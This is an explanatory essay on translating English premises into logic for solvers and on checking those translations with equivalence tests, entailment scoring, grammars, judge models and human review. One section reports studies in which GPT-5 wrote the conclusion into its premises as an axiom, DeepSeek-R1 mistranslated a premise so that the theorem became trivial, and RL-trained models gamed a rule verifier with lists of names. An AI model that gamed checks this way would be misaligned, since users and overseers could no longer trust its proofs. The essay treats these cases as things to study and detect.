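An answer of True or False deserves more trust, provided the premises don't contradict one another. The reader has to check that the query is translated faithfully and that each formula used in the proof follows from the sentence it translates. The reader doesn't need to look for information missing elsewhere in the translation, because adding it wouldn't invalidate the proof.

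The harm from omitting a premise in translation depends on what happens when the solver returns Uncertain. Suppose a cockpit door opens only if the solver proves that a person may enter. If the translation omits the premise that Ben has no licence, the door stays shut and no harm is done. If the door instead opens unless the solver proves that the person may not enter, the same omission lets Ben in.

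## Can a model write its own answer into the premises?

A model can decide on an answer and then write premises that lead to it. For example, if it has concluded that Ana may enter the cockpit, it could list MayEnter(ana) among the premises, and the solver would prove the query in one step. In the main study of this problem, two leading models of 2025 rarely wrote premises to fit an answer when they produced the formulas and the proof together. But one of them, GPT-5, did so dozens of times when it had to find a proof from formulas it was not supposed to change.

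### What the solver rules out

With chain-of-thought, the written reasoning may have no effect on the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tests for this by cutting the chain short or inserting a mistake and checking whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model may have settled on the answer by other means and written the reasoning to fit. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives the example of a misleading hint in the prompt that changes a model's answer even though the written reasoning never mentions it.

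When a solver computes the answer from the formulas, the formulas can't be an explanation made up after the answer was produced. Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, built a system for this purpose, in which a model translates a question into a program or a formal goal and a separate program executes it. They call the translation a faithful explanation because it shows how the system got its answer. But a faithful explanation can still be an inaccurate translation. The reversed cockpit rule, for example, explains exactly why the solver answered True for Ana, but it misstates the English rule.

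A misleading hint can still affect a solver's answer, but only by changing a formula, and a reader can inspect the formulas. (This protection disappears if the system falls back on chain-of-thought, or if the model overrides the solver's verdict.)

The formulas don't show why the model chose them. It may have considered several readings of a sentence, worked out what the solver would return for each, and kept the one that gave the answer it expected. Lyu and colleagues say they don't claim the translation stage is interpretable.

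### Reasoning during translation

Some hidden reasoning is harmless and necessary for translation. One of SatLM's school problems mentions chickens and cows, then refers to "animals". Ye and colleagues point out that the model has to recognize that "animals" means the chickens and cows together. The model did this while translating and wrote correct formulas. The formulas don't show that reasoning, but a reader can easily check them against the text.

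An example from Lyu and colleagues leaves more to the model, because the question, whether a pear would sink in water, comes with no facts. The model generates questions about the densities of a pear and of water, answers them from memory, and writes both numbers as facts in a logic programming language. The solver then compares them and concludes that the pear would not sink. The comparison is correct, but the answer depends on the two numbers, and a model inclined to answer that pears sink could have written a higher density for the pear.

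The model can legitimately look at the query while it translates the premises, for example to decide how to divide a phrase such as "Nazi German politician" into predicates, as long as the formulas still mean what the sentences mean.

### Can a model prove both answers?

Kim and colleagues use "formalization gaming" to mean unfaithful translation that allows a proof that a faithful translation would not. The definition depends on the outcome and doesn't require intent. The reversed cockpit rule would count as gaming for "Ana may enter", because it makes a proof possible, but not for "Ben may not enter", because it prevents one. Since an honest mistake can fit the definition, the study looked for a systematic pattern, including under prompts designed to encourage gaming.

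Kim and colleagues gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 303 problems, 203 from FOLIO and 100 from Multi-LogiEval, a collection of yes-or-no questions that take three to five steps of reasoning. Each model wrote its formulas and proof in Lean 4, could revise the code when Lean rejected it, and attempted every problem three times in each condition. In the unified approach, the model produced the formulas and the proof together, under three conditions:

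- Baseline: the model decides for itself whether the conclusion is True, False or Uncertain.
- Directed: the prompt tells the model which answer to prove, once True and once False. If it can't find a proof, it may report Failure.
- Nudged: the prompt also warns that "a straightforward literal translation" may not be enough, and it no longer includes an example of a model reporting Failure.

In the baseline condition, 94% to 98% of the definite answers were right. This alone is weak evidence that the translations were faithful, because a model could score just as well by solving the problem itself and writing the answer into the premises.

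The directed condition is a better test. A model that writes whatever premises a proof needs could prove the same conclusion both true and false. If the formulas are faithful to the problem, at most one proof can succeed, unless the original premises contradict one another. After Kim and colleagues removed eight faulty FOLIO problems, neither GPT-5 nor DeepSeek-R1 proved both answers to any remaining problem in the directed condition. In the nudged condition, GPT-5 did so on four problems and DeepSeek-R1 on none.

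Both proofs succeeded more often on Multi-LogiEval, for 3 to 11 of the 100 problems depending on the model and condition. Ambiguous questions explain some of these cases. One question is, "Alex got sunburnt, then was the weather sunny?" If this means "if Alex got sunburnt, the weather was sunny", the answer is yes, because it was sunny according to the premises. If it means that both things happened, the answer is no, because the premises imply that Alex didn't get sunburnt. Kim and colleagues attribute 33 errors to problems in the dataset, namely such ambiguities and reversed negations, and 27 to unfaithful formulas.

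They also had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, check the formulas behind 124 wrong definite answers from the unified approach. It judged the formulas faithful in 95 cases. But a valid proof from faithful formulas should give the right answer, so most of these cases must involve a faulty or ambiguous question, or an error that the judge missed. In the other 29 cases, the most common fault was added general knowledge (11 cases). The model had written the conclusion itself as a premise in only two cases.

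Kim and colleagues conclude that unified generation showed no systematic gaming, but the nudge may have had a small effect. In the nudged condition, 35% of wrong answers (17 of 49) rested on unfaithful formulas, compared with 16% (12 of 75) in the other two conditions combined. A simple significance test on these counts gives p ≈ 0.03, but this overstates the evidence because the same problems appear in several conditions.

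In one baseline case, DeepSeek-R1 explicitly departed from the text's meaning. A FOLIO conclusion mentions "a design by Max", meaning one that Max created. The model used the predicate Adores and wrote in its chain of reasoning that it was reading the phrase as designs Max adores. In the same chain it reached the answer Uncertain, but it then answered True. The correct answer was False, and the judge did not detect the substituted predicate.

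### When the formulas are locked

In the two-stage approach, the model first writes only the formulas, with a placeholder for the proof. It then receives this code along with the English text and must replace the placeholder with a proof. The prompt forbids changing the formulas, but the model could still change them because it writes out the whole code again. Kim and colleagues compared the two versions of the code afterwards.

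Definite answers became less reliable for both models. The table gives the share that were right, in percent:

| Model | FOLIO: baseline | FOLIO: two-stage | Multi-LogiEval: baseline | Multi-LogiEval: two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.8 | 70.5 | 98.2 | 90.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.9 | 78.2 | 96.7 | 82.8 |

GPT-5 added axioms, which are premises that Lean accepts without proof, in 107 of 909 attempts. Two of these were on faulty problems. The judge sorted the other 105:

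| What GPT-5 added | Cases |
|---|---|
| The conclusion itself | 59 |
| General knowledge that the text doesn't state | 17 |
| An invented fact | 13 |
| A statement that makes the premises contradictory | 12 |
| Other unfaithful changes | 2 |
| Faithful additions | 2 |

GPT-5 seems to have added axioms mainly as a last resort. It did so on 88 problems, and on 73 of those it added an axiom in some runs but not in others. On these 73 problems, runs with an added axiom took 2.06 attempts on average, compared with 1.31 for runs without one.

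DeepSeek-R1 added or changed an axiom only twice, yet on FOLIO questions whose answer is Uncertain, it gave an unjustified definite answer 55 times across the three runs, up from 12 in the baseline condition. Kim and colleagues trace its errors to the first stage, where it mistranslated premises. Comparing the stages cannot reveal these mistranslations, because the formulas were already wrong when the model locked them. The study therefore has no count of them to compare with GPT-5's 107.

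The prompts may account for some of the decline. The baseline prompt contained an example of a model answering Uncertain, whereas every example in the two-stage prompts had a provable conclusion. The first stage always stated the conclusion as the theorem to prove, even when the conclusion was false and the model needed to prove its negation. GPT-5 reversed the theorem in 26 cases, which mostly corrected this problem. The experiment therefore doesn't show that separating translation from proof made the answers worse.

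### The medals in Tokyo

Both models had trouble with a FOLIO problem. One of its premises is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and its conclusion is that the United States won the most medals in the last summer Olympic games, which took place in Tokyo. The correct answer is True.

| | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | WonMostMedalsInLocation(US, Tokyo) | wonMostMedals(US, lastOlympic) |
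| Conclusion | WonMostMedalsInEvent(US, LastOlympics) | wonMostMedals(US, lastOlympic) |
| Change in the second stage | Adds the conclusion as an axiom | None |
| Final answer | Uncertain | True |

GPT-5's translation follows the wording closely. The premise is about a place and the conclusion is about an event, so the proof needs a rule connecting them: if a country won the most medals in the place where an event was held, it won the most medals at the event. GPT-5 instead added the conclusion itself as an axiom, and Lean accepted the proof. GPT-5 still answered Uncertain because it identified the added axiom as illegitimate.

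DeepSeek-R1 connected the premise to the conclusion while translating, by writing both as the same formula, so the proof only has to repeat the premise. Its chain of reasoning includes the remark that reading the premise as a statement about the event "would make the theorem trivial", and its translation uses that reading. The answer was correct, and the judge missed the mistranslation.

DeepSeek-R1's step resembles the one with the chickens and cows, since most readers would also take "in Tokyo" to mean "at the last Olympics". The difference is that the problem about the medals tests exactly this inference, and the formal proof no longer contains it. With an explicit rule, a reader could ask whether the rule is true. (It isn't true in general. Tokyo also hosted the 1964 Games, so the rule would credit the United States with the most medals there as well.)

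Examples like this one matter because the judge isn't reliable enough to establish how often models do this. When Kim and colleagues checked 50 cases by hand, they found six in which the judge had missed an error, and others in which it had marked a correct formula as wrong. Correct answers may also rest on unfaithful translations that no one detected. Kim and colleagues studied only two models and didn't try stronger pressure to game the formulas.

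### What carries over to solver pipelines

In Logic-LM, SatLM and LINC, the solver searches for the proof, so a model can't do what GPT-5 did and add the conclusion to the premises after failing to find a proof. The solver also determines the answer. In the Lean experiments, the model reported the answer itself, so GPT-5 could call a conclusion Uncertain after proving it.

DeepSeek-R1's mistranslation would work just as well in a solver pipeline, because Prover9 or Z3 will return True if the premise and the query are the same formula. The model has to write its answer into the formulas before the solver runs. Reasoning models may already have an answer by then, since they often try to solve problems they are only supposed to describe. A model could therefore fit the formulas to its answer, though this doesn't show that models do so.

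A repair loop can give the model another chance to change the premises. Logic-LM's loop gives the model no direct reason to change what a valid formula means. McGinness and Baumgartner's systems for PrOntoQA also request a repair when Z3 returns the same result for the query and its negation. The model can comply by restoring a fact it left out or by adding the answer as a premise. On a dataset where the right answer may be Uncertain, such a loop would push the model towards adding premises that the problem doesn't support.

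### Rewarding the right answer

Prompts can encourage gaming, but training could make a model do it routinely. *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes* (2026) describes a reward with one term for the output's format and another for the solver's result. The second term depends only on whether the code runs and its result matches the known answer, so wrong formulas earn full credit if they happen to give the right result.

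In logic problems, such a reward could favour gaming. A model that solves the problem privately and writes its answer as a premise is right as often as it would be with chain-of-thought. It therefore earns more reward than it would by translating the problem faithfully wherever chain-of-thought is more accurate than the solver, as it has often been on FOLIO. The incentive is weaker in optimization problems because finding the best solution without a solver is hard. This is a prediction based on the reward, not an observed result.

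The closest experimental evidence comes from a task in which the model has to find a rule instead of applying one. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a logical rule that separates them. If train0 has a red car and goes east, and train1 has a blue car and goes west, a good rule is "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". But a model can also write eastbound(train0), which states the answer without explaining it. A program that checks only whether the formulas give each train the right direction accepts both.

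To tell a general rule from a list of names, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars and tested the same formulas again. The rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails. Models from the GPT-5 family and Olmo 3, which had undergone reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, produced such lists, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral never did. These shortcuts appeared 40 times on the ten easier levels and 458 times on the ten harder ones. GPT-5-mini produced none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. GPT-5 sometimes wrote the list as a rule that a train is eastbound if it contains one of several cars identified by name.

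These models differ in many ways besides their training, so Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of one model with different checks. The copy rewarded only for getting the directions right began to use shortcuts partway through training, and then used them more and more. The copy whose formulas also had to pass the renaming test hardly used them. The experiment covers only one type of puzzle, and the renaming test doesn't transfer directly to translation, where faithful premises have to name Ana and Ben.

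Both studies tested GPT-5, and differences between the tasks may explain why it behaved differently. Helff and colleagues gave it the directions that its rule had to reproduce, so it could copy them. Kim and colleagues told it which answer to prove but allowed it to report Failure.

### Rewarding a faithful translation

Training a model to translate also goes wrong if the reward ignores meaning. In *FormaRL* (2025), a model rewarded only for writing mathematical statements with valid syntax soon learned to write the same simple, irrelevant statement for every problem. This stopped when the reward also required a language model to judge the statement consistent with the problem, and a manual review found no sign that the trained model was exploiting the judge. *ReForm* (2025) likewise rewards a statement only if it compiles and a judge model finds it consistent with the question.

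Such a reward is only as reliable as the judge. *Mathesis* (2025) checks the syntax and meaning of statements, sends those that pass to a prover, and uses the outcomes to train the translator further towards provable statements. If the judge passes a version that is easier to prove because its meaning is slightly different, this training may favour it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes the general danger that the average reward can rise while performance on the intended task declines.

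*AIProver* (2026) compares the model's theorem with a reference version and makes most of the reward depend on the match. A complete proof earns 0.90 if the theorem matches, 0.60 if it half matches and 0.30 if it doesn't match. A matching theorem without a complete proof earns 0.50. A model that can state the right theorem but not prove it can therefore earn more by proving a half-matching theorem instead, but not by proving an unrelated one.

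*AuXSpec* (2026), which trains models to write formal specifications for programs, blocks several specific shortcuts. For example, a model gets no reward if it copies the given test cases into its program, and a separate check tests for specifications that are true of everything.

Solver feedback can also improve translation. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) translates requirements into a logic for statements about time. It reports that rewarding outputs that passed its checks produced formulas equivalent to the intended ones over 30% more often than training on examples alone. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) reports that further training led models to write SMT programs that were better grounded in the problem and less often trivial. Both results are evidence against the idea that training with a solver inevitably teaches a model to game its formulas.

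A model can't write its answer into the premises if it doesn't write the premises. In *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) supply each problem in English and in formulas, and train the model only to build the proof. The model may use a statement in a later step only if it is a given premise or an SMT solver has confirmed that it follows from earlier statements. A valid step that makes no real progress scores 0.3 instead of 1. The formulas are available because the stories in the training data, ProverQA, were generated from them. A contract doesn't start as formulas, so someone or something has to translate it first.

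## How can the translation be checked?

A solver takes only formulas as input, so it can't compare a formula with an English sentence. Automatic checks instead test for invalid formulas, compare different translations of the same sentence, or compare a translation with a formula from another source, such as a grammar of English. The best check is nearly perfect on simple, templated sentences, but a person still has to read the formulas translated from ordinary prose.

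### Repairing what the solver rejects

Pan and colleagues measured how many translations ran before and after Logic-LM's repair loop, and how many of those gave the right answer (all in percent):

| Dataset and model | Ran: before | Ran: after | Correct if run: before | Correct if run: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, GPT-3.5 | 87.3 | 95.6 | 73.6 | 74.1 |
| FOLIO, GPT-3.5 | 66.7 | 84.3 | 61.8 | 64.3 |
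| FOLIO, GPT-4 | 79.9 | 85.8 | 80.4 | 79.9 |
| AR-LSAT, GPT-3.5 | 11.3 | 21.8 | 57.7 | 60.3 |
| AR-LSAT, GPT-4 | 32.6 | 39.8 | 60.0 | 58.8 |

With GPT-4 on FOLIO, repair made 12 more of the 204 translations run, and about nine of those gave the right answer. Without repair, Logic-LM used chain-of-thought to answer the 41 questions whose translations failed, and got about 30 right, nearly the same rate. So repair probably did little to raise the score here, but 12 more answers came with a solver's derivation.

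Over three rounds of repair on FOLIO, the share of translations that ran kept rising while accuracy levelled off. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the solver's error messages, which help only with formulas that fail to run. Suppose the model omits the quantifier in the cockpit rule and writes MayEnter(x) → Pilot(x). The solver reports that x is unbound. Adding either ∀x or ∃x removes the error, but only ∀x gives the right rule. With ∃x, the formula is true whenever at least one person may not enter, so it places almost no restriction on who may enter.

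### Building a formula from its parts

*NL2Logic* (Putra, Basuki and colleagues, 2026) prevents most syntax errors by having the model fill in a syntax tree rather than write formulas. The tree has a formula's outermost quantifier or connective at the top and its parts below. For "All people who regularly drink coffee are dependent on caffeine", the model first identifies "for all x". Another call to the same model then finds the "if … then" in the rest of the sentence, and the process continues until each piece is a single predicate. An ordinary program then collects all the names in the tree and writes the code for Z3.

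Putra and colleagues replaced Logic-LM's translation step with this method and tested 13 open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. About 99% of translations now ran with every model, compared with anything from 1% to 94% before. Accuracy improved much more on ProofWriter than on FOLIO, as these three models show (in percent):

| Model | ProofWriter: Logic-LM | ProofWriter: with NL2Logic | FOLIO: Logic-LM | FOLIO: with NL2Logic |
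|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 90 | 31 | 41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 91 | 22 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 32 | 86 | 31 | 38 |

Some of this gain comes from more translations running. But 94% of Gemma 2 27B's translations on ProofWriter already ran before the change, so most of the rise from 60% to 90% must come from better formulas.

On FOLIO, nearly every NL2Logic translation ran, but the answers were hardly better than guesses. Accuracy ranged from 26% to 41% across the 13 models, and guessing among the three labels would get about 33%.

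One likely reason is that NL2Logic translates each sentence separately. Putra and colleagues give the example of a premise that John is Alice's father and a hypothesis that he is her parent. The method produces two unrelated predicates, father and parent, so the solver can't derive the hypothesis from the premise. Words with a built-in negation also cause problems. The parser treated "John is unable to walk" as the negation of "John is not unable to walk", then treated that sentence as the negation of the first, and got stuck in a loop.

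Breaking sentences up can make a capable model perform worse. In a separate test on FOLIO, Gemma 2 27B scored 40% with NL2Logic and 61% with a method that lets the model write whole formulas but limits each next word or symbol to what the formal language's grammar allows.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Divide and Translate*, break sentences up for a different purpose, which is to get complicated meanings right. One of their examples is "The Sales division is toured on two consecutive days, and on no other days." In Logic-LM, GPT-4o translated the first half correctly, but its formula for "and on no other days" was true in every situation, so the translation would allow a third tour. A correct formula is:

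∃d (toured(d) = Sales ∧ toured(d + 1) = Sales ∧ ∀e (toured(e) = Sales → (e = d ∨ e = d + 1)))

Their system, CLOVER, has the model find the simplest complete statement in the sentence and add the remaining pieces one at a time. The model translates each longer version so it can build on the previous formula. Ryu and colleagues wrote correct formulas by hand for part of AR-LSAT and compared GPT-4o's translations with them. CLOVER was more accurate than Logic-LM at every level of complexity, and the gain was largest for the most complex formulas. They also report that CLOVER beat earlier solver-based systems on seven benchmarks.

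Developers can also train a model to avoid typical mistakes. In *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (2026), cited by Suo and Emami (2026), Thatikonda and colleagues sorted translation errors into types and used them in training to improve small models. Even better-trained models make mistakes, so their formulas still need checking.

### Asking about a concrete situation

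A solver can check whether two formulas are equivalent, meaning that they agree in every situation, but not which of them matches a sentence. CLOVER uses this check to choose among several translations of a sentence. It first discards any that are invalid or can't be true. Z3 then sorts the rest into groups of equivalent formulas, and the simpler version of the method picks the largest group. This differs from LINC's vote, which counts matching answers rather than equivalent formulas.

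This vote fails if the model makes the same mistake most of the time, as Ryu and colleagues found it sometimes did. CLOVER's other method looks for a situation in which two translations disagree. Suppose the model has produced both versions of the cockpit rule:

- ∀x (MayEnter(x) → Pilot(x))
- ∀x (Pilot(x) → MayEnter(x))

Z3 can find a situation where one formula is true and the other is false. For example, if Ana is the only person, has a licence and may not enter, the upper formula is true and the lower one is false. CLOVER then prompts the language model to classify the English sentence as true or false in that situation. "Only licensed pilots may enter the cockpit" is true, because nobody without a licence may enter, so CLOVER discards the lower, reversed formula and compares the remaining one with the next candidate.

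This turns a question about symbols into one about Ana. The model can still answer it wrongly, especially if it misreads "only" the same way again. And if every candidate translation reverses the arrow, there is no disagreement to ask about.

### Testing what a translation entails

Suo and Emami check a translation against a reference, a formula that someone has already established as correct. Their method is called SIV, for Structural Inference Verification. It derives two lists of statements from the reference:

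- Statements that a correct translation must entail. A translation that fails one of these has lost information.
- Statements that a correct translation must not entail. A translation that entails one of these says too much.

A theorem prover called Vampire then tests the translation against both lists.

With the faithful cockpit rule as the reference, the rule itself is a statement that a translation must entail. SIV can produce a forbidden statement by deleting the "if" part, which leaves ∀x Pilot(x), or "everyone is a licensed pilot". Here is how four translations fare:

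| Translation | Entails "only licensed pilots may enter"? | Entails "everyone is a licensed pilot"? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∀x (MayEnter(x) → Pilot(x)) | Yes | No | Passes, correctly |
| ∀x (Pilot(x) → MayEnter(x)) | No | No | Fails, because the rule is missing |
| ∀x (MayEnter(x) ∧ Pilot(x)) | Yes | Yes | Fails, because it says too much |
| ∀x (MayEnter(x) ↔ Pilot(x)) | Yes | No | Passes, wrongly |

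The reversed rule fails because it allows Ben to enter without a licence. The version with "and" implies that everyone is a pilot, so everyone who may enter is a pilot and the first test passes. Only the forbidden statement catches the error. The last version adds that every licensed pilot may enter, which neither test detects. Detecting it requires another forbidden statement, such as the "exactly when" formula itself.

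SIV combines the results into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 2T / (T + P + C)

P is the number of required statements, T is how many of them the translation entails, and C is how many forbidden statements it entails. One of Suo and Emami's examples mistranslates "Holding companies hold several companies" as "every holding company holds every company". The mistranslation entails both required statements and two forbidden ones, so its score is 4/6, or about 0.67. Smatch++, which measures how much two formulas overlap when drawn as graphs, gave it 0.94, because only one quantifier is wrong. When Suo and Emami put a "not" in front of whole formulas, which reverses their meaning, Smatch++ still gave the results 0.86 on average, while SIV gave them 0.02.

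In a test with 1,865 deliberately damaged formulas, SIV scored the reference above the damaged version more than 99% of the time. For a harder test on real translations, Suo and Emami had 150 premises from FOLIO translated by GPT-4.1, by GPT-4.1 with a list of the reference's predicates, and by the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Of the 450 outputs, 434 were well formed. A language model screened these 434 for errors, and an expert then labelled 121 of them, including all that the model had flagged. The other 313 labels depend on the language model, so they may include errors it missed.

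The review confirmed 29 errors. In 14, the translation used predicates that didn't match the reference, and SIV is designed to flag such cases instead of relying on their scores. The other 15 were errors in the logic. SIV gave translations with major errors an average score of 0.20 and correct ones 0.80. The mistake in the last row of the table, where "if … then" had become "exactly when", scored a perfect 1.0. Suo and Emami have since written a test for it, which lowers that translation's score to 0.889.

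There is only weak evidence that SIV separates right from wrong translations better than simpler measures do. The comparison used 185 translations with matching predicates, and only 10 were wrong. Given one correct and one incorrect translation picked at random, SIV scores the correct one higher about 84% of the time, compared with 81% for Smatch++. This difference could easily be due to chance.

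A more basic limitation is that SIV needs a reference formula. A developer comparing translators on FOLIO has one, but someone translating a new contract doesn't, and if they had a correct formula, they wouldn't need the model's translation. Using another model's formula as the reference would only measure whether the two models agree.

A user without a reference translation can list by hand the statements that must follow from the original text and those that must not. Someone who knows the cockpit rule can say that "anyone without a licence must stay out" must follow from it and that "every licensed pilot may enter" must not. A solver can then test any translation against both statements. These statements also need translating, but they can be short and specific, and a person can choose the ones that matter most.

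### Comparing a translation with a grammar

Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, derive the reference formulas from the English sentence without using a language model. They rely on the English Resource Grammar, a large set of rules about English that linguists wrote by hand. The check has four steps:

1. The grammar analyses the sentence, and a further program works out the possible orders of its quantifiers and negations.
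2. A converter with fixed rules turns each reading into a first-order formula.
3. The system matches the predicate names in the model's translation with those in the reading, allowing for differences such as "saw" and "see" but not for synonyms.
4. Z3 checks whether the translation is equivalent to the reading.

FOL-Proof certifies a translation that matches at least one reading. It rejects a translation only if it has searched all the readings it can convert and none matches. Otherwise it abstains, for example because the search took too long.

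A translation should be checked against several readings because many sentences have more than one. "Every student read a book" may mean that each student read some book or that they all read the same one. A comparison with a single reference translation would count one of these readings as an error.

Clark and Katz tested FOL-Proof on ProofWriter, PrOntoQA and a similar collection called RuleTaker. They also tested it on LongFaithCheck, their own set of 2,000 long sentences paired with formulas. Half of these formulas contain one deliberate error, and FOL-Proof classified all 2,000 pairs correctly. When three small language models translated sentences from the four collections, FOL-Proof's verdicts agreed with the official formulas at least 99.7% of the time.

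They then answered whole questions with a program that reasons from facts and if-then rules. In one version it used the first translation of each sentence that ran, and in the other it used only certified translations and declined to answer if any was missing. The results are in percent:

| Dataset | First that ran: right, of all questions | First that ran: right, of those answered | Certified only: right, of all questions | Certified only: right, of those answered |
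|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 76.5 | 85.2 | 25.5 | 100.0 |
| RuleTaker | 85.3 | 88.4 | 70.2 | 100.0 |
| PrOntoQA | 51.1 | 98.6 | 56.7 | 100.0 |

Across more than 48,000 questions, every answer the system gave using certified translations was right. But it declined to answer about three quarters of the ProofWriter questions, because a single uncertified premise blocks an answer.

These are excellent results on very regular English. Clark and Katz used a language model to help adapt the converter to each dataset's conventions, such as whether "the cat" names an object or a category. They didn't test FOLIO or contracts, where the sentences are longer and less regular. Even on ProofWriter, FOL-Proof abstained on 22% of the official formulas, although these were correct.

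The grammar also allows readings that few people would intend. FOL-Proof accepted formulas meaning "no A is P" as translations of "Some A is not P", so "Some pilot is not licensed" could be translated as "no pilot is licensed". The grammar produces this reading by letting "not" apply to the whole sentence.

Checking each sentence separately also cannot reveal a fact that no sentence states. In the problem about *Walden*, for example, no sentence states that Harry is a person.

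A rejection from FOL-Proof is about meaning, so it can guide repairs that a syntax message can't. Clark and Katz took 500 rejected translations from LongFaithCheck and gave the language model three attempts to correct each one:

- When the prompt only asked the model to try again, it succeeded in 4.8% of cases.
- When the prompt included a short diagnosis, such as a wrong quantifier, it succeeded in 22.8%.
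- When the prompt also showed the closest formulas derived from the grammar, it succeeded in 62.6%.

In the last condition, the model could succeed by copying a formula, so its success is weak evidence that it understood the error. Even when given an acceptable formula, it failed more than a third of the time, which suggests that these small models had trouble with formulas this long.

### Judge models and translation back into English

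The easiest check to set up is to ask a language model whether the formula matches the sentence. In a related method, back-translation, a model turns the formula into English, and a program, a model or a person compares the result with the original sentence. One strict form then translates the English back into logic and uses a solver to test whether the two formulas are equivalent.

Clark and Katz compared both methods with FOL-Proof on correct formulas and on copies with one deliberate error. The table gives the share of correct formulas that each check accepted and the share of faulty ones that it rejected, in percent:

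| Check | ProofWriter: accepted correct | ProofWriter: rejected faulty | LongFaithCheck: accepted correct | LongFaithCheck: rejected faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOL-Proof | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 80.1 | 97.8 | 98.8 | 49.9 |
| Majority of three judges | 99.4 | 61.1 | 99.9 | 26.8 |
| Back-translation with a solver | 90.3 | 22.0 | 0.9 | 98.8 |

(For back-translation, the ProofWriter figures come from Qwen alone and the LongFaithCheck figures from a majority of three models. FOL-Proof's perfect scores on ProofWriter owe something to the selection, since the test used only correct formulas that it had already certified.)

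On long sentences, the judges accepted almost all formulas, including most of the faulty ones. The majority vote did worse than Qwen alone because the other two judges, Mistral and Phi, rejected even fewer faulty formulas. When the formulas came from language models instead of deliberate edits, these two rejected only 5% and 11% of the incorrect translations of long sentences. Back-translation, by contrast, rejected correct formulas along with faulty ones, because it requires two more translations and the models nearly always changed something in a long sentence.

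All three models are small, with at most about 7 billion parameters, so these figures are weak evidence about the judges developers would use today. The judge that screened translations for Suo and Emami agreed with their expert on 87% of labels, about as often as two people agreed with each other. But a judge with a high rate of agreement can still have particular blind spots, and the stronger judge that Kim and colleagues used missed DeepSeek-R1's mistranslation of the premise about medals in Tokyo.

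Back-translation can miss some errors however well the original and the back-translation are compared. Suppose a model treats "only licensed pilots may enter the cockpit" and "every licensed pilot may enter the cockpit" as equivalent. Given the first sentence, it writes a formula with the implication reversed, which means the second. When asked to put the formula back into English, it writes "Only licensed pilots may enter the cockpit". This matches the original word for word, even though the formula is wrong. Clark and Katz make the general point that a systematic error in translating into logic can survive the translation back.

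A program with fixed templates would avoid this. It would translate the reversed formula as "for every x, if x is a licensed pilot, then x may enter the cockpit", whatever the original sentence was. The English is clumsy, but anyone who compares the two sentences carefully can see the mistake. This check still depends on accurate descriptions of the predicates, which the model usually writes.

### What a human reviewer has to do

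The solver's proof shows a reviewer which formulas to compare with the text. Some indirect evidence suggests that people are not very reliable at such comparisons. Two annotators in Suo and Emami's study judged the same 50 translations and agreed on whether they were correct 84% of the time. The study also found that 16 of the 150 FOLIO premises, about 11%, had faulty official formulas, even though people trained in logic had written them. Some disagreement comes from ambiguity rather than carelessness. Clark and Katz cite an audit by Brunello and colleagues (2026) in which up to 48% of sentences in translation datasets had more than one legitimate reading.

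None of these studies measured how accurately or quickly someone without training in logic can review formulas, or compared this with reviewing a chain-of-thought. We can still count the checks each task requires for, say, a proof that uses six premises and fifteen steps. With formulas, the reviewer makes seven comparisons, one for each premise and one for the query. With a chain-of-thought, the reviewer has to check the model's reading of the same six premises and all fifteen steps. The steps are in ordinary English, which is easier to read but also makes a fallacy easier to overlook.

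The solver saves the reviewer less work when the deduction is short. In the confidentiality agreements, a conclusion may follow from one clause in a step or two, so the solver saves little, and the reviewer has to read logical symbols as well. A lawyer would probably do better to read the clause and the model's explanation.

Even an imperfect review can help a lot. If 98% of formulas are correct, about 11% of proofs that use six formulas contain at least one wrong formula. A reviewer who notices four out of five wrong formulas would reduce this to about 2.4%. The share would be higher if the reviewer and the model misread the same sentences, which is likely with words such as "only" and "unless".

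Reviewers may be able to check a translation by answering questions about concrete situations, without reading every formula. CLOVER asks a language model such questions, but a system could ask a person: "Ana has a licence, and the crew keeps her out. Does this break the rule?" A pilot or a security officer can answer this without knowing any logic, and probably more reliably than they could interpret an implication arrow in a formula. As in CLOVER, the questions only cover differences between the translations that the system compares.

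### Approving the rules once

Reviewing formulas for every question would be too slow for most uses, but many questions depend on the same rules. An airline could have a model translate its access policy, ask someone who knows the policy to correct and approve the formulas, and then reuse them. When a question about Ben arrives, the model only has to translate the facts about him and the query. The reviewer has already carefully checked the most difficult sentences, those with conditions and exceptions, and doesn't have to check them again for each question.

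An approved set of rules also gives the model a fixed list of predicates, which removes one of the main sources of error. When GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B chose their own predicates in Suo and Emami's tests, 71% to 78% of their translations used some predicates that differed from the reference. When GPT-4.1 received the list, all its predicates matched. Suo and Emami also cite work by Brunello and colleagues in which leading chat models translated sentences with more than 90% accuracy when given a fixed list. That accuracy would still leave mistakes in the facts and queries that nobody reviews.

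The list needs clear definitions as well as names. If Pilot(x) means "holds a valid licence today", the model must not write Pilot(ben) when Ben's licence ended in March. Writing the definition in English helps both the model and whoever checks its output.

The airline can also keep a set of test cases with known answers and run them whenever someone changes a rule. For example, the answer must be False for a person without a licence and Uncertain for a licensed pilot about whom nothing else is known. With the reversed cockpit rule, the answers would be Uncertain and True, so both tests would fail before the rule affected anyone. A mistake that passes the review and the tests is more harmful here than in a single translation, because it affects every later answer that depends on the rule.
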